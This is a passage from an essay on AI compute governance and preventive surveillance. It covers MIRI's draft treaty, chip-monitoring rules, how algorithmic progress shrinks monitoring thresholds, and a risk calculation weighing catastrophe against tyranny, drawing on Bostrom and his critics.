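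Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, and chips would lock down unless their owners installed a new set. Unlike an ordinary sunset clause, this would penalise the people being watched, because their chips would stop working if the approvers failed to agree on new rules. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the old rules, but if this took too many signatures, a few governments could still refuse to sign until the others met their demands.

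Two possible safeguards would limit how approvers could change the rules. A "baseline ruleset" would work like a bill of rights, allowing small computations whatever the approvers decided, but it would be very difficult to build into early versions. A "ratchet" would let the rules become looser but never stricter, which would prevent abusive additions but also stop the approvers from responding to new dangers. Any fixed limit would also become less effective as training became more efficient.

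MIRI's draft would let fewer people change the rules. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the thresholds, reduce the permitted cluster size or widen the limits on research. The change would last 30 days unless an Executive Council approved keeping it longer. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China. Other countries would accept monitoring but have no vote on the council unless those two admitted them.

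Each of the two powers would have a veto, so neither could expand the rules alone. But either could also block a proposal to relax them, even if the danger had passed and every other country wanted the monitoring to end.

### When the same danger needs fewer chips

A monitoring regime is especially likely to grow with AI, even if its purpose stays the same, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year.

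Suppose an authority promises to prevent only one dangerous capability, and training a model with that capability initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above that size, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100 chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, so 10²⁶ would take them about 200 years. The table shows how much five years of progress could shorten that time.

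| Yearly fall in computation needed | FLOP needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | About 5 × 10²⁴ | About 10 years |
| Threefold | About 4 × 10²³ | About 10 months |
| Sixfold | About 1.3 × 10²² | About 9 days |

At the threefold rate, anyone with $500,000 worth of chips could acquire the forbidden capability within a year, using a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. To keep the same level of protection, the authority would have to cut the permitted cluster to about five H100s after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. After five years the limit would be a fifteenth of an H100, which a high-end gaming computer already exceeds, so the authority would have to monitor homes as well as data centres.

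The rate is uncertain. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The sixfold case is slightly beyond the fast end of that range.

A later study gives some reason to expect slower progress on small computers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past improvement came from switching to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer's advantage grows with computation, so small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. A hobbyist might therefore not benefit from every discovery that helps a large company.

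Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. An authority that expected to revise its thresholds gradually might have to widen its monitoring within months.

Monitoring could also spread from training to the use of models. MIRI's draft is mostly meant to stop people from creating dangerous models. Scher and colleagues write that if one already existed, governments would also have to control how people ran it, which would require more invasive measures. Inspectors might need to know what users were asking it to do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously require such measures, but models have become much more capable since then.

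### Watching researchers instead

Scher and colleagues do not want to monitor home computers. They doubt it is possible and say it is "certainly not morally desirable". They would instead stop the research that makes small computers dangerous. The treaty would restrict research on training methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or reduce the computation it needs, on ways to train large models outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

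Governments would have to ban funding, teaching or publishing the most tightly restricted work. US and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues hope the monitoring can use non-invasive methods and focus on a small group. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

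The research ban would therefore keep the monitoring of computers narrow by increasing the monitoring of what people study and say to one another. What the ban covers might also have to change. If a different approach to AI needed only a few researchers and ordinary computers, inspectors couldn't detect it by counting chips at TSMC and would have to find out what those researchers were thinking about.

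One of the draft's own precedents shows how such limits can outlast their justification. Until 1996, the United States used its arms export rules to restrict the development and use of cryptography. Officials could honestly call these restrictions narrow at the time, because few people outside governments used strong encryption, but the same kind of mathematics now protects online banking.

### Ending the watch

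A government could avoid some of this growth by promising only a short pause. If the dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP, a limit of 10²⁴ leaves a hundredfold margin. That margin would last about four years if the compute required fell threefold each year, and from just under three years to nearly eight across the range that Ho and colleagues give. The government could therefore probably keep the original threshold throughout a two-year pause without monitoring smaller computers or banning research.

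MIRI's team wants a much longer halt, potentially lasting decades. Scher and colleagues argue that even five years might not be enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and that a short pause would leave other problems unsolved, including mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Expecting a pause to solve more problems makes it harder to say when it should end.

Baker and colleagues think governments probably cannot block a fixed capability indefinitely, because chips and training methods keep improving. They suggest that monitors study the newest models before similar ones become cheap, so that other people have time to build defences. For example, companies could use an advanced model to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals had a model that could exploit them. Once the defences were ready, the authority could raise its threshold and stop watching smaller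 developers.

This is the most promising way to keep the regime narrow, but it works only if defences are possible. Scher and colleagues expect that some AI-assisted attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, will be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. If they are right, the regime could never safely raise its thresholds for those dangers. As with the renewal of any surveillance power, the monitors would also supply much of the evidence on whether they were still needed.

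### Would a few powerful gatekeepers be safer?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the restrictions. They add that malicious people could ignore licensing rules.

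Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the restrictions would create new dangers. If only a few companies could offer advanced models, those companies would gain power over everyone else, and a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products built on it. The policy might also fail if someone leaked a single powerful model. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the places where an attack would do damage. Governments could, for example, improve the detection of new diseases and help hospitals secure their computers.

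Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central control of chips, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they warn, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, they suggest shared control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency. Aarne and Petrie argue that governments frightened enough to adopt flexHEGs would impose some oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs could be more private than the alternatives.

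These replies may justify taking the risk, but they do not show that the monitoring would stay narrow. The critics' point about cost is also hard to dispute, since MIRI's own estimate of a threefold yearly fall leads to the same conclusion. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous advanced AI will be. Someone who expects it to cause human extinction may accept monitoring of researchers and computers that would seem intolerable to someone who expects it to resemble earlier technologies.

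### Why China questioned Nvidia

A dispute in 2025 showed how inspected parties might regard these tools. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips but published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had one, and its security chief wrote a few days later that backdoors and remote "kill switches" would help hackers.

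Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from sending restricted chips to China. The bill would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location within 180 days after enactment. As introduced, it would also have the Commerce Department study further security mechanisms. Supporters could fairly call a location check narrow, but Chinese officials had reason to worry about what the later mechanisms might do.

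Their suspicion was also convenient, because China wanted its companies to buy more Chinese chips, but it was not absurd. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. MIRI's draft, published that November, lists remote deactivation, the kill switch Nvidia had warned about, as a possible tool. It would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance.

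Designers can make such tools easier to trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would work only if both processors agreed. They also propose detailed tests of one device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. That chance would fall to about 10 per cent if a spy had tampered with only 100. They note that stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device.

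### Talks between two governments

Official moves in 2026 fell far short of these proposals to let foreign inspectors approve a company's training runs. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks that it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

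In the United States, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September that relies on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) called this self-policing. The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, a law that places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can update that threshold without full approval from the European Parliament.

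Even MIRI's treaty would not create a world government. Its technical body would have no intelligence service and would depend on national agencies to find hidden projects. Either great power could veto an inspection, including one on its own territory. Because the two are rivals, each would have a strong reason to object if the other used the system to steal its secrets, but much less reason to object if the other used it to watch its own researchers.

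## How sure of its restraint would one need to be?

No treaty, court or sensor can make a monitoring authority's restraint certain. People might still reasonably accept a preventive world government if it prevented enough harm to outweigh the risk that it would become a tyranny. How much risk they should accept depends mostly on how dangerous the world would be without such a government.

### The break-even calculation

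Suppose that permanent tyranny and a global catastrophe would be equally bad. A preventive world government would then be worth having only if

*fall in the chance of catastrophe > rise in the chance of tyranny*

If the government cut the chance of catastrophe over a century from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, it could add at most 8 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. A constant risk of about 0.08 per cent a year, or one in 1,200, adds up to 8 per cent over a century. Nobody knows the real figures, so these and the ones that follow are illustrations.

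Existing guesses fall on both sides of this line. Somin asked readers to imagine a risk of 1 per cent a year, which is 12 times too high. Caplan guessed 25 per cent over 1,000 years for a world with one country. That averages about 0.03 per cent a year, which is low enough, but it counts only totalitarian governments that last a millennium.

The inequality leaves out the harm that monitoring does even when nobody abuses it. Bostrom accepts that people who think everything they say and do is recorded may become more guarded and conventional. This harm would begin on the first day, whether or not tyranny ever followed. If a century of it were 1 per cent as bad as a catastrophe, the most that people could accept would fall from 8 points to 7.

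### Changing the assumptions

In this table, the government cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent over a century unless the row gives other figures.

| Assumption | Most tyranny risk worth adding | Constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad | 8 per cent | 0.08 per cent |
| People can reverse the tyranny, so it is a tenth as bad as the catastrophe | 80 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
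| The catastrophe spares most people, so permanent tyranny is ten times as bad | 0.8 per cent | 0.008 per cent |
| The government lasts ten years, and the danger is the same every year | 0.8 per cent | 0.08 per cent |
| The government lasts ten years, and cuts the danger in that decade from 5 to 1 per cent | 4 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| The government cuts the danger over a century from 90 to 10 per cent | 80 per cent | 1.6 per cent |

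People could accept a far higher risk of tyranny if they knew they could later overthrow it. But rulers can use surveillance to prevent an overthrow, so the founders could not simply assume that one would be possible.

The third row matters because Bostrom counts an event that kills 15 per cent of the world's people as devastation. The survivors might rebuild within a few generations, while a permanent tyranny would never end. He set the threshold below extinction because he thought a smaller disaster could outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future might disagree.

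Limiting the government to ten years does not relax the yearly standard unless those years are unusually dangerous. A short term does give the authority less time to grow strong or change its leaders. But if its cameras and databases remained after it ended, some of the risk would remain too.

Defenders of intrusive monitoring can point to the last row. Bostrom argues that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He would probably be right in a world with "easy nukes". But he also says that the strength of his case is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and nobody knows that probability.

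### What record would prove a risk of one in 1,200?

Founders could not learn from experience that their safeguards were this reliable. If many countries adopted the same safeguards, observers would need about 3,600 country-years without any of them becoming a tyranny to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk was below one in 1,200. With fifty countries, that would take 72 years.

Even then, the record would come from countries with foreign rivals and open borders, which a world government would not have, so the founders would have to rely on arguments about incentives and design. If they underestimated the risk tenfold, they could mistake a bad bargain for a good one.

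### Would the government reduce the danger?

The calculation assumes that the government would use its powers to prevent catastrophe. Some critics object that Bostrom assumes a government that can reduce the risk will do so. Many governments could tax pollution but subsidise fossil fuels instead, because the industries that benefit have more influence than the people harmed by the pollution. A narrow group that captured a world government might likewise ignore a danger if preventing it would be expensive for them.

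Such a government might also create dangers. Bostrom suggests that it could keep nuclear weapons as a buffer against any state that tried to break out. It might suppress inventions that threatened its hold on power, including some that would have protected people. States have also killed on a huge scale. In the 1970s the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's population, and a world government that caused the deaths of the same share of humanity would exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

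Defenders can reply that an engineered plague would threaten the rulers too, so even a selfish government would have a reason to stop it. This is a good answer for plagues, but a weaker one for dangers that rulers could escape or that came from their own weapons. If the government had only a 50 per cent chance of using its powers as promised, and otherwise did nothing useful, the expected benefit would fall from 8 points to 4, and the acceptable risk of tyranny would also halve.

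Monitoring might also create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the few people willing to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which creeping surveillance radicalises more people and so makes the world more vulnerable.

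The size of this effect matters a great deal. Suppose that monitoring stops 99 of every 100 would-be attackers. If it also doubled their number, two would get through for every 100 who could have acted without monitoring. It would have to multiply their number a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. Ćirković gives no estimate, and his main illustration is fictional. Even in the novel, Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire radicalised by ecological ideas. But if a single pathogen release could kill billions, even a small increase in the number of attackers would be serious.

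In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim describes a danger that surveillance would do little to remove. Even if no single invention could destroy civilisation, he argues, it might still collapse because useful technologies increasingly depend on one another. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours if something failed. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and one failure can affect many farms at once. If a system needs all of its 100 parts, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has about a 63 per cent chance of failing.

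Manheim hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock causing complete collapse is almost certain. He accepts that the hypothesis would be wrong if engineers became good at finding weak points in advance, or if new technologies made critical systems more robust. Computer networks are already resilient because engineers designed them that way. But if 4 of the 10 points of risk came from such collapses, a government that removed 80 per cent of the rest would prevent only 4.8 points. Its worldwide monitoring network would also be one more complicated system that could fail.

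### Who decides what threatens humanity?

So far, everyone has agreed on what counts as a catastrophe or a tyranny. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that such judgements can be neutral. They are responding to a proposal by the political scientist Nathan Sears to treat dangers to humanity's survival as a security matter, much as states treat dangers to themselves. Calling something a security threat helps leaders justify exceptional measures. If they treat every risk, however distant or uncertain, as a direct and looming threat, they can keep finding reasons for emergency powers.

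Hobson and Corry see the vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic sign of where this thinking may lead. They warn that powerful states may present their own interests as humanity's, and that the result could be "the practices of a global security elite". For example, a state that expected to run the world government might not regard its own rule as tyranny, so it could accept a level of risk that would horrify the countries it governed.

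Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom. He reads Bostrom as proposing measures that would raise the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. On this reading, a Panopticon would be justified only if the world were unlucky enough to need one. But the people who measure the threat may gain power by exaggerating it.

### Would a careful system prevent a worse one?

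Bostrom gives two reasons why people might build a surveillance system before settling these doubts. One is that a careful project started in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one started in a crisis.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of such a crisis in the next century, and a 40 per cent chance that a system built in panic would become a tyranny. Waiting then carries an 8 per cent risk of tyranny. The careful system would exist whether or not the crisis came, so its own risk over the century would have to be below 8 per cent, less than a fifth of the risk from a system built in panic.

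The careful system's safeguards would also have to survive the crisis. If frightened leaders removed them half the time, and the system then became as dangerous as one built in panic, those cases would bring back 4 of the 8 points. The risk from everything else would have to stay below 4 per cent. Congress did something similar after Pearl Harbor, when it overrode census confidentiality.

Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk, calls rulers' use of emergencies to take power the "stomp reflex". He discussed it on Australian radio during the covid-19 pandemic. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, published a notice of the talk, *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), which mentions concerns that rules introduced in extraordinary circumstances may quickly become the norm.

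Some statistical evidence supports him. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more power in an emergency. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily. Countries that give their leaders such powers may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the powers caused the deaths. Governments also sometimes end emergency tools, as Singapore did with its contact-tracing system.

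The stomp reflex supports Bostrom's fear of what governments would build in a panic, but it is also a reason to expect them to seize a careful system if one already existed.

### Hours of warning and years of building

Bostrom's other reason, which also underlies his standby system, is that an emergency may leave no time to build anything. States could also be slow to agree. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades but managed only limited disarmament. Bostrom adds that the world might have to act before everyone could see the danger, for instance because explaining it would reveal how to build the weapon.

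Rapid progress in AI could make this worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if a century of history had taken only ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their choice would probably have been "filled with far more risks".

This is a good argument for preparing early, but it applies to safeguards as well as surveillance. The same paper counts extreme concentration of power among the dangers to prepare for, and recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries in advance. Officials could switch on a standby surveillance system within an hour, but they could not create independent courts in that time. If the founders built the surveillance system first, an emergency might come before there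 was anything to restrain the people running it.

A standby system would also be available to whoever came to power next. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a would-be tyrant takes control of the authority, and a 5 per cent chance that such a person makes their rule permanent. The chance of permanent tyranny over a century is then about 10 per cent. If the standby system raised the tyrant's chance of success to 30 per cent, the risk over the century would be about 45 per cent. To keep the added risk within the original 8-point limit, the system could raise the chance of success to no more than about 10 per cent.

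It also would not stop every attack. It could help if a blogger published a dangerous recipe and officials noticed at once. But someone who secretly grew a pathogen would give no public warning, so the cameras might still be off when they released it.

### Measures that need less trust

Governments can reduce some of the danger without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests that suppliers of biological materials should check their customers, and that laboratories should give staff better ways to report wrongdoing. He notes that a dangerous technology might need expert skills and special equipment for its first few years. Screening staff at certain laboratories could help during that period and give others time to build defences.

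He would also discourage some research and speed up protective work. For example, laser isotope separation might make it easier to enrich uranium in a small plant, while better air filters would protect people from airborne diseases. Ćirković proposes mapping how technologies lead to one another, so researchers could identify the dangerous ones before anyone invented them. A good map might also help an attacker, so parts of it might have to stay secret.

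| Measure | What officials need to watch | Main threats left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on materials and equipment | Suppliers, buyers and stocks | Weapons made from common ingredients, and secret state programmes |
| Checks on laboratory staff | Selected workers and experiments | Amateurs, and methods that spread beyond the laboratories |
| Limits on dangerous research | Funding and certain projects | Unforeseen dangers, and discoveries in countries that ignore the limits |
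| Vaccines, air filters and detection of outbreaks | Mostly diseases | Nuclear explosions, and plagues that spread faster than the defences |
| Backup food, power and communications | Mostly infrastructure | Attacks that kill people directly |

A government could expand any of these measures beyond its original purpose, for example by extending staff checks to political opinions or using customer records to trace dissidents. But a list of DNA buyers reveals much less than a camera around every neck, and abusing it would do less to help a tyrant stay in power.

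Partial measures also raise the standard a world government would have to meet. Suppose that together they cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent and add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. A world government that reduced the chance of catastrophe to 2 per cent would then prevent only 4 more points. Its risk of tyranny would have to be below 4.2 per cent, or about 0.04 per cent a year, which is roughly half the original limit.

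But if someone discovered how to make an "easy nuke", partial measures would achieve very little. No vaccine protects people from a nuclear blast, and backup supplies might help the survivors but would not save the cities.
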